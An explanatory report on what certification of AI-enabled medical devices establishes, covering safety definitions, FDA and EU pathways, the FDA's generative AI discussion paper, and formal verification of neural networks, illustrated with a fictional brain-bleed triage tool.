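# Safety assurance for AI-enabled medical devices: what certification can and cannot show

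## What does it mean to call a medical device safe?

An AI-enabled medical device is a product with a medical purpose in which a trained model produces some of the output. It can be a machine, such as an ultrasound scanner that takes its own measurements, or software alone, running on a hospital server or a patient's phone. Before a company may sell one, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. "Certification" here means the official permission that follows, such as clearance or approval in the United States or the CE mark in Europe.

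*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), distinguishes the model, a mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction, from the device, the whole product, which contains one or more models. In older medical software, programmers write the rules by hand. For example, if the pressure in an infusion line passes a set value, the pump stops and sounds an alarm. An engineer can read that rule, ask whether the value is right, and test what happens above and below it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) points out that makers kept the critical functions of infusion pumps and pacemakers tightly defined so that their behaviour stayed predictable.

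Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing the corresponding rule themselves. They collect, say, head scans that radiologists have already labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (often millions of them) until its outputs match the labels well. The finished model contains no written description of what a bleed looks like. Even after seeing the model's output for one scan, an inspector cannot easily work out from those numbers what it will output for the next.

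Makers also fail to specify everything they want from a device. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system uses 48 items from the electronic patient record, which misses some of the fluid that a patient loses. It could therefore recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The software would be working correctly on the data it has, so this would not be a malfunction in the usual sense.

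Most makers of AI-enabled medical devices are companies, including the large scanner manufacturers. The users are mainly hospital clinicians, though some devices go to patients at home. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, of such devices permitted for sale in the United States. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and that none of them used generative AI. The true number of AI-enabled devices is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and does not regard the list as comprehensive. MedTech Dive reviewed the list in May 2026 and found that most of the devices were in radiology.

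### A device that flags brain bleeds

From here on, this report uses a fictional radiology product as its example. Without the software, a radiologist reads a hospital's head CT scans in the order they arrive. Some scans show bleeding in the brain, and a delay in treating it can kill patients or leave them unable to speak or move. The software examines each new scan and moves those with a suspected bleed to the front of the queue. It does not diagnose, and the radiologist still reads every scan.

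The maker tested the software on 10,000 scans, of which 200 showed a bleed. The software flagged 190 of those 200, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the test catches, is 95%. It also wrongly flagged 980 of the 9,800 scans without a bleed and left the other 8,820 unflagged. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged, is 90%.

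There is a trade-off between the two figures. A model of this kind typically gives each scan a score, and the maker sets the threshold above which the software flags a scan. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false flags. Software that flagged every scan would have a sensitivity of 100% but would be useless, because giving every scan priority leaves the order of the queue unchanged. Even at the chosen threshold, the software flags 1,170 scans, and only 190 of them, about one in six, show a bleed.

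Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately the software sorts scans. Neither measures how many patients are injured, so drawing a conclusion about safety from them takes several more steps.

### From a missed bleed to a risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards for any kind of product. It defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the example, the harm is the lasting brain damage a patient suffers because surgery for the bleed came too late. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a bleed that the software fails to flag.

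Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has occurred. The study supplies the first two for the bleed software, since 200 patients in 10,000 have a bleed and the software misses 10 of them. It doesn't measure the third. A radiologist may still reach the unflagged scan within minutes, or an emergency doctor may be worried enough to call. So the probability of harm by this route is lower than 10 in 10,000, and how much lower depends more on the hospital than on the software.

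The same sum must also include less obvious ways the software can cause harm. Flagging a scan moves it ahead of others in the queue. The scans with the ten missed bleeds now wait behind flagged scans that arrived later, most of which show no bleed, so those ten patients may be worse off than they would have been without the software. The same applies to patients with other emergencies that the model was not trained to detect.

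A risk control is a measure that removes a hazard or lowers a risk. The hospital might require a radiologist to read every unflagged scan within a fixed time. The residual risk is the risk that remains after that, in this case the chance that a patient with a missed bleed deteriorates before the time is up. It is an acceptable risk if the people responsible judge it worth taking because the software brings 190 other bleeds to a radiologist sooner. A separate standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, covers how makers choose and check risk controls.

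### What "safe" means to engineers and to everyone else

ISO/IEC define safety in clause 3.14 of the guide as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and the guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Clause 6.2 adds that all products contain hazards and therefore carry some residual risk, so a product that is safe in this sense can still hurt somebody.

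Most people hear the word differently. *The Cambridge Dictionary* describes safety as a state of not being in danger or at risk, and a law dictionary defines "safe" as out of harm's way. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) cites both as signs that the public may lean towards an absolute notion of safety. In clause 4, ISO/IEC write that the public often misunderstands "safe" as protected from all hazards. They advise against using the word as a mere adjective, because readers are likely to take it "as an assurance of freedom from risk", and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". By the same logic, "software that flags 95% of brain bleeds" is a better label than "safe AI".

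The engineers' definition owes a great deal to William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*. Lowrance argued that anything can cause harm under some circumstances, so nothing is entirely free of risk and "nothing can be said to be absolutely safe" (quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*). There are only degrees of risk, and hence degrees of safety. AIP's *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial by Harold L. Davis from the same year, concluded from this that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives should decide whether it is acceptable, and so whether the thing is safe.

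In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and credits Lowrance for the classic form of the definition. He adds that anyone judging whether a risk is acceptable must ask to whom it is acceptable, and given what else. The patient whose bleed the flagging software misses bears the risk, while other patients and the hospital benefit. Habli also holds that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so an honest statement of safety includes a degree of confidence.

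Habli departs from the editorial's division by regarding risk itself as partly a social construct, because the estimate depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how people will actually use the tool. This seems right, and it means that judgement enters before the public or its representatives are consulted. The division still holds in a weaker form, because a study of 10,000 scans can show that the software misses one bleed in twenty, but no study can show that this rate is low enough.

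If safe means acceptably risky, the word can sound odd, because people accept some very large risks when the reward is large. In their EHS Today article, the safety engineers Fred Manuele and Bruce Main give the example of motor racing. The driver Mario Andretti recalled years in which as many as six of his colleagues died, yet there was no public outcry to end the sport. Manuele and Main also report a NASA requirement that the chance of losing a crew be no more than 1 in 10,000 missions. A group of safety practitioners overwhelmingly called that risk unacceptable but could not agree to recommend that space flight stop. "Acceptably safe" therefore means that somebody has weighed a danger against a benefit and agreed to the trade. Because the phrase doesn't specify how big the danger is, there is good reason to ask for the number as well.

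*Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a review from June 2026, treats tolerance as weaker than acceptance, since people may put up with a risk without endorsing it. It also stresses that people ask whether a risk was imposed on them fairly. The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not distinguish tolerance from acceptance. A patient in an emergency department who has probably never heard of the software sorting the scans has neither accepted nor tolerated its risk in any ordinary sense. A regulator and a hospital have made that decision on the patient's behalf.

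### Two claims that a certificate might support

Calling a medical device "safe" can be a strong claim that it will cause no harm in any use. It can also be a weak claim that its maker has reduced the identified risks to an acceptable level in a stated operating context, meaning the patients, equipment, users and workflow the device works with. Regulators ask makers for something close to the weak claim, though the precise legal tests vary by jurisdiction. The IMDRF expects a manufacturer to reduce identified risks to acceptable levels and to demonstrate that the clinical benefits outweigh the residual risks.

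The strong claim has defenders, at least as an ambition. Manuele and Main met safety practitioners who believed that zero risk was the only legitimate goal for a workplace. Zero risk can be worth pursuing even if nobody will ever reach it. But a certificate is a statement about a device as it is on the day of sale, and that statement is either true or false.

The two claims differ greatly in scope. The strong claim covers every hospital, every scanner and every way anyone might use the software, including a tired doctor who takes the absence of a flag as proof that there is no bleed. The weak claim covers only a specified context, such as emergency head CTs in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan. Even with the weak claim, the maker cannot assume perfect users. ISO/IEC require attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means departures from the intended use that anyone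 familiar with human behaviour could predict. The tired doctor's mistake surely qualifies, but feeding the software scans of the spine probably does not.

The two claims need different kinds of evidence as well as different amounts. To establish the strong claim, a maker would have to rule out harm for every possible scan and for everything people might do in response. Ten thousand test scans would cover only a small part of that. The weak claim needs a finite, though not easy, body of work: a list of hazards, an estimate of each risk, evidence that the controls work, a stated level of acceptable risk with reasons for it, and some reason to think that the hospital resembles the study. IMDRF lists over-reliance and alert fatigue among the typical risks of AI-enabled devices, and warns that such risks may develop over time and escape detection in testing or early use. For example, a radiologist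 who has seen five false flags for every real one may start to treat all flags casually, and a study that only runs the software on stored scans cannot show this.

The two claims differ most clearly in what would prove them wrong. A single patient harmed by the device permanently refutes the strong claim. The ten missed bleeds in the study do not strictly refute it, since a missed bleed is a hazard and may not have harmed anyone, but they make it very hard to believe. A single injury does not refute the weak claim, because the maker had already said that the software misses about 5% of bleeds. The weak claim fails if the software catches only 80% of bleeds in the stated context and this raises the risk above the accepted level, or if the staff never follow the time limit for unflagged scans. It can also stop being true even if the device does not change. ISO/IEC want the tolerable level reviewed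 when technology improves, so if a rival product caught 99% of bleeds at the same cost, ten misses might no longer be acceptable.

The weak claim is most open to objection because it covers only identified hazards. It remains true even if a patient is harmed by a hazard that nobody had listed. We can fault the maker for a poor search if the hazard was reasonably foreseeable, since ISO/IEC call for identifying all such hazards, but an unforeseeable hazard leaves the patient just as badly off with nobody to fault. For this reason, Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that safety has to mean more than low calculated risk. Engineers can estimate the probability of some failures, but there are always others they have not thought of, and the calculation itself may be wrong.

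Hansson illustrates this with ships. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder today with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable, and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, in case the analysis is wrong. In the bleed-flagging example, the closest equivalent to a lifeboat is the radiologist who still reads every scan, including those the software did not flag.

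## What do regulators certify when they let an AI device onto the market?

Permission to sell a device is a legal finding whose wording depends on the country and the route. The maker of the bleed-flagging software could apply to the FDA by one of three routes or seek the CE mark in Europe, and success would establish something slightly different in each case. All of these findings are versions of the weak claim, but they differ in how much of it anyone has checked for that device.

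### The American definition of safety, phrase by phrase

The FDA defines a safe device in 21 CFR 860.7(d)(1), which dates from 1978. Under this definition, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh any probable risks. This comparison assumes the device is used for its intended uses and under its intended conditions, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also "adequately demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

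"Reasonable assurance" sets how sure the FDA must be, but the rule gives no figure, such as 95% confidence. Officials judge whether the evidence as a whole is adequate, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the study of 10,000 scans without either misreading the law.

"Valid scientific evidence" ranges from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a device already on sale, provided that qualified experts could fairly draw a conclusion from it. A study on stored scans can therefore count. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions, such as one radiologist's praise for the software, cannot show that a device is safe. However, the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable, so one radiologist's account of a missed bleed can count against the software.

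Regulators weigh "probable benefits" against "probable risks" for patients as a group. The ten patients whose bleeds the software misses get no benefit, and the rule doesn't require that they do. The rule also makes a device's safety depend on its benefit. In a hospital where radiologists already read every scan within minutes, the same software with the same ten misses would bring almost no benefit to outweigh the harm, and might fail the test.

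The maker writes the statement of intended use, so it largely decides how broad a claim it has to prove. The FDA also considers the conditions of use that a company suggests in its labelling or advertising, which makes it harder to apply for a narrow use and then advertise a broad one. If the application for the bleed-flagging software covers only adults, the finding of safety does not apply to children, although a doctor may still use the software on a child.

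The word "unreasonable" makes the rule weaker than a requirement for evidence that a device poses no risk. Regulators must judge which risks are unreasonable, and section 860.7 does not define the word. On one natural reading, a risk can be unreasonable even when the benefits outweigh it, for example because the maker could have removed it with a trivial change to the software.

The FDA judges effectiveness separately from safety. It asks whether the device will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population", which again need not mean every patient. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence for both findings, from studies it has run or paid for. The FDA reviews those studies but does not normally test the software on scans of its own.

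### Approval, De Novo and 510(k)

How fully the FDA applies this definition to a product depends on the product's route to market. The agency sorts devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need, from class I (such as elastic bandages) to class III (such as implanted pacemakers).

Class III devices go through premarket approval. The FDA examines the evidence for the particular device and decides whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. This is the most demanding route, and few AI-enabled devices take it.

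The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. The FDA decides whether the general rules for all devices, plus any special controls it writes for the new type, are enough to give reasonable assurance. If they are, the maker may sell the device, and the type goes into class I or II. In 2018 the FDA used this route for ContaCT, Viz.ai software that looks for signs of stroke in CT images and alerts a specialist. The decision created a class II type for software that triages radiology images, which would probably include the bleed-flagging software.

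Later products of the same type can use the third route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the device rather than "approving" it.

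Suppose the predicate catches 94% of bleeds with a specificity of 90%. The bleed-flagging software compares well because it catches 95% with the same specificity. The FDA can clear it without deciding afresh whether flagging scans does patients more good than harm, or whether missing one bleed in twenty is acceptable. Matching the predicate doesn't establish that the software is safe, because the predicate itself may not be very safe.

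Section 860.7 of the FDA's rules lists the purposes for which the agency determines safety and effectiveness: classifying devices, setting performance standards for class II devices and approving class III devices. The list does not include 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court, quoting the lower court, wrote that "the 510(k) process is focused on equivalence, not safety". Under section 807.97, a company that uses a clearance to give the impression of official approval is misbranding the device.

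The standard for comparison can also fall over time, because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. If the original device missed 10 bleeds in 200 and each successor missed one more than the device before it, each step might look too small to matter, but the fifth successor would miss 15. Special controls can prevent this if they set a minimum level of performance, but comparison with a predicate alone does not.

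More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure reported by 24x7, a trade magazine for people who manage hospital equipment. So for almost every AI-enabled device in an American hospital, the official finding is that it compares well enough with an earlier product.

Clearance does bear on safety. When the FDA put triage software into class II, it found that the controls for that type could give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and every new device of that type must meet them. The FDA weighed benefit and risk once, for the type, and each clearance adds a comparison between the new device and an existing one. How much assurance this gives about a particular product depends on how good the original judgement was and how closely the product resembles the one that prompted it. Clearance does not imply that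 anyone has run a clinical trial of the new device.

### The European test

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Annex I requires devices to be safe and effective but, much like the American rule, allows some risk. Any risks must be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and compatible with a high level of protection, given the current state of the art.

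The regulation adds a duty that section 860.7 does not spell out. Under Annex I, makers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Even if the benefits already outweigh a risk, the maker must lower the risk further if it can do so without losing benefit. An automatic reminder when an unflagged scan has waited too long would help the ten patients whose bleeds were missed and do little harm to the others, so the maker would need a good reason to leave it out. Lowering the threshold is a harder case, because the duty to reduce risk stops at the point where the extra false flags would delay patients with real bleeds.

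In Europe, which has no equivalent of the FDA to make the decision, the maker of any device outside the lowest risk class engages a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. It audits the maker's quality system and examines its technical documents. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker then declares that the device conforms and applies the CE mark. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment almost always needs this assessment, and the bleed-flagging software would fall into one of the higher risk classes if a wrong output could contribute to a death.

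A notified body depends heavily on what the maker shows it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a CE certificate while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone, a fraud that French inspectors uncovered in 2010. The present regulation, partly a response to that scandal, tightened the supervision of notified bodies. However, a 2023 amendment lets makers keep selling many devices certified under the older, looser directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class. A product with a CE mark in December 2026 may therefore have been certified under the old rules.

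The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of such systems must manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also consider fundamental rights, which device law does not mention in the same way. The Act makes these checks part of the existing device assessment, so the maker does not need a second certificate. As under device law, the maker must judge the residual risk acceptable.

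The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and in its original form its duties for medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it also proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. Under that proposal, the Commission could later introduce similar requirements through device law. Neither proposal would change the basic test of whether a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits.

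Great Britain has its own system under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supervises it, "approved bodies" do the work of notified bodies, and the mark is called UKCA. Britain also accepts CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, so a British hospital may rely on a European assessment.

### American rules still in draft

The FDA applies its general legal test for medical devices to AI and has never written a separate one. It explains how it interprets that test in guidance, which does not bind makers but shows them what reviewers expect. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends what an application should include, such as how the maker collected its data and how well the model performed for different groups of patients.

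The American Medical Association welcomed the draft's advice on labelling and urged the FDA to finish the guidance, while another group complained that it "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after release, as RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs staff, reported. It was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA then made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, along with issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

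Generative AI is harder to fit into the existing scheme. The FDA defines it as models that imitate the structure of their input data to generate synthetic content, such as text or images (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The bleed-flagging software, which is not generative, outputs either "flag" or "no flag", and a tester can mark each output right or wrong. A chatbot that advises people about headaches might receive any question in any wording, and several different replies might be acceptable. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA warns that methods developed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit such products.

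The warning comes from FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years after that. The October list of priorities suggests that the agency hopes to move faster this time.

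### Two axes of risk

An FDA discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes placing each generative AI function on a grid. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices onto the market, describes the paper in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

One axis is what the software does. At the low end, it gives information without directing action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the next level, it gives information that directs action, such as urgent advice to seek emergency care. Beyond that, it takes action itself, first under a clinician's supervision and, at the high end, with full autonomy. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

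The FDA's examples show how the axes interact. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital for chest pain ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can be fatal.

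The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a maker could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do. It would count both sending people to hospital needlessly and failing to send those who need to go as harms. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians because people without medical training are less able to notice an error, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

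*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard. Lenz, a device regulation expert, argues that as software becomes more autonomous, human oversight falls and the probability of harm rises, so the activity axis stands in for probability and the other axis for severity. The comparison is useful but loose, because autonomy affects only one component of the probability of harm, the chance that somebody catches a mistake in time. It doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes, and an autonomous system that errs once in a million cases may well hurt fewer people than one that only gives advice but errs once in ten. The grid is best understood as a way to decide, before anybody knows the error rate, how much evidence to ask for.

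### Examining software like a doctor

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evidence, similar to how doctors are evaluated. Examiners set doctors examinations, watch them at work and then rely on continuing checks, without testing them on every case they might meet.

Benchmarking is the equivalent of the examination. The maker runs the finished product through large sets of test questions without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker and the FDA would choose among them according to the product. Three concern safety: whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its intended scope and indicates when it is uncertain. Four cover clinical skills such as gathering information and calculating doses. Two measure whether performance stays consistent across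 repeated runs, different wordings and different groups of patients, and the last applies to software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.

Benchmarks cannot show how a product behaves in a clinic, so the FDA adds what it calls clinical confirmation. In the least demanding form, the maker runs the software on records of past patients. In a "shadow" deployment, the software works on live cases but staff do not see its output. Makers could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge the software's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. The FDA would expect more clinical confirmation for functions higher on the grid, but it would not require a prospective study for every device.

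A licensing examination for doctors works partly because examiners know which human abilities go together. A doctor who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly read a thermometer, so nobody has to test for it. The analogy with generative models is weak here, because testers cannot assume that a model that succeeds on hard questions will also succeed on easy ones, or on the same questions reworded. The elements on repeated runs and rewording address part of this problem, but the tester still has to guess which variations matter.

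Regulators examine the finished product. Many of these products will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company. The FDA suggests that developers of these models could voluntarily file confidential information about them, which device makers could then refer to. The filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to make the case for its own product.

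Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath. This seems to conflict with the Medical Futurist's statement that no device on the FDA's list uses generative AI. The two sources may differ on whether to count a product whose language model has no part in the medical decision.

The FDA's most consequential question in the paper is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of the software in one population, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The firm sells services to such companies, but its first argument is sound. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant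 to make it in practice. If the FDA made the trade now, certification would establish less about a device at the time of sale than it does today, and the first patients would bear the extra uncertainty.

### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Few people object to requiring more evidence for riskier functions. The disputes are about who decides what is risky and who is accountable for it.

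The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the business federation, accepts the two axes as a concept but objects that they give no consistent basis for placing a device. Companies might describe similar products differently, and reviewers might disagree about where to place them. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that sharp steps in the grid would tempt makers to design around a boundary instead of the risk. It does not want a device's position on the grid to become an unofficial substitute for its statutory class. Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to classes I to III.

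The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It prefers tests of specific tasks under stated conditions, because "competency" implies a general, human-like ability that the tests have not shown. This seems right as a matter of language, and the wording affects how people read the result. A finding that software recognised 97 of 100 simulated emergencies is harder to over-interpret than a finding that it is competent. But the FDA's list of elements is already fairly specific, so the two sides may disagree less than the letter suggests.

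The disagreement about patients as users is more substantial. The Chamber argues that a tool should not rank as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and wants the FDA to take into account any qualified person who reviews the output before the decision. That is fair when someone does review it, but a patient who reads a reassuring answer at home may never make the appointment, leaving the output unreviewed.

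Providers told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). In an earlier consultation on how devices perform in practice, medical groups likewise wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The providers' position is hard to reconcile with giving a product a lower risk rating when a doctor checks it, because part of the safety claim then depends on the doctor, who would prefer not to be responsible for it and may not have the necessary time or information.

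### Clinical software that nobody reviews

The discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are medical devices, and Covington calls this a threshold issue for many developers. Whether a function counts as a device determines whether the FDA asks for any evidence that it is safe.

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims is usually not a device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also excludes several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and, under certain conditions, for keeping electronic patient records.

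The most important exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional and lets that person independently review the basis for them, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software. The software must also not analyse medical images or signals. The bleed-flagging software fails that condition, so it needs clearance. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug, with its reasons and sources, might not need review, although a wrong drug can do as much harm as a late scan. The exclusion assumes that the doctor will check the reasons. Europe has different rules for what it regulates, but it also regulates by intended purpose. Subject to conditions, it exempts hospitals from much of the regulation for devices that they make and use themselves.

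A product may lack a certificate because it failed the review, because its maker never applied, or because the law did not require one. A clinician looking at two programs on the same screen may have no easy way to tell which of them a regulator has examined.

### Does anyone think that a certified device is infallible?

A sceptic could object that the strong claim is a straw man, and as an account of the law, this is correct. The legal tests require "reasonable" assurance, "acceptable" risk and "substantial" equivalence, and no regulator has promised a device that never harms anyone. The fact that certified devices sometimes hurt people therefore does not show that certification fails.

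But most people who rely on certificates have not read the law. The best-known evidence of how people interpret official permission concerns medicines, and in two US surveys a sizeable minority overestimated what it guarantees. In a 1999 study by Robert Bell, Richard Kravitz and Michael Wilkes, 43% of 329 adults surveyed in Sacramento, California, believed that companies could advertise only "completely safe" prescription drugs to the public. In Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin's 2011 national study of nearly 3,000 adults, 25% believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and 39% believed that it approves only "extremely effective" ones.

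These figures do not apply directly to AI-enabled devices. People choose to take a pill and often read about it first, but a patient in an emergency department may not know that software has sorted the scans, and would then have no opinion about its certification. The surveys are also old, and they did not include clinicians, who know from experience that devices fail.

Professionals are more likely to make the milder mistake of confusing clearance with approval. The FDA expected people to confuse the two, which is why there is a rule against presenting clearance as approval. Even the Medical Futurist, a specialist publication, calls the products on the FDA's list "FDA-Approved" in its headline, although nearly all of them have only been through 510(k). Someone who reads "approved" may well infer that a government agency tested the bleed-flagging software, found that it helps patients, and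 would expect it to work in their hospital, even if they don't infer that it is infallible. In a typical clearance, the agency read the maker's own tests, found the software comparable to an earlier product, and did not consider that hospital.

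## Can a mathematical proof show that an AI device will not harm anyone?

A mathematical proof might show that a device will never harm anyone, which no number of test scans could do. The strongest argument for this is that a proof can cover every input at once. For example, the proof that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees covers all flat triangles without measuring any. If someone could prove the right statement about the bleed-flagging software, it would hold for every head scan ever taken, including kinds that no tester thought of. Engineers already prove things about ordinary software in this way.

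### How to prove something about a program

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a written specification. For the infusion pump that stops when the pressure in the line passes a set value, an engineer first describes the program mathematically. At each step, the program reads a pressure p and switches the motor off if p is above the limit. The engineer then writes the specification: for every reading p from 0 to 1,000, if p is above the limit, the motor is off at the end of the step. Finally, the engineer proves that the description implies the specification. This proof takes one line, but a proof for real pump code can take thousands, and a program called a verifier does much of the proving.

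The proof holds for every permitted reading, so nobody has to test each one, but it doesn't rule out harm from a broken sensor that reads 20 when the true pressure is 200.

The same steps work for a neural network, and the first is easier than for most software. A network is already a mathematical function, built from additions, multiplications and simple switches. The difficulty lies in finding something to prove about it. Researchers most often choose a property called local robustness, which means that tiny changes to an input do not alter the output. Let a be a stored scan, aᵢ the brightness of its pixel i, and f(a) the software's output, "flag" or "no flag". The property is:

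For every scan x: if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(a).

The property to be proved is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε (epsilon), a small number that the engineer picks. Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible images to check. One slice of a head CT typically has 512 × 512 pixels, or 262,144. If each pixel can get one step brighter, get one step darker or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 262,144 versions of that slice.

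### Why networks resist proof

Engineers who certify ordinary software can follow every path through the code. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that this does not work for neural networks, which have huge numbers of intermediate values without meaningful names. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive ("on") or zero otherwise ("off"). If an engineer knew which neurons were on, the rest would be simple algebra. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

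Verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most of these patterns. Suppose that only one pixel changes, and let x be the change as a fraction of ε, so that x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, and another outputs −x when x is negative. Each outputs 0 otherwise. The network's score is 2 minus both outputs, and the software flags the scan if the score is at least 0.5. A quick calculation that bounds each neuron separately allows both to output 1, which would make the score 0, so the proof fails. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. The second neuron is off when x is zero or positive, and the first is off when x is negative. The score is therefore at least 1 in both cases, which proves that the flag never disappears.

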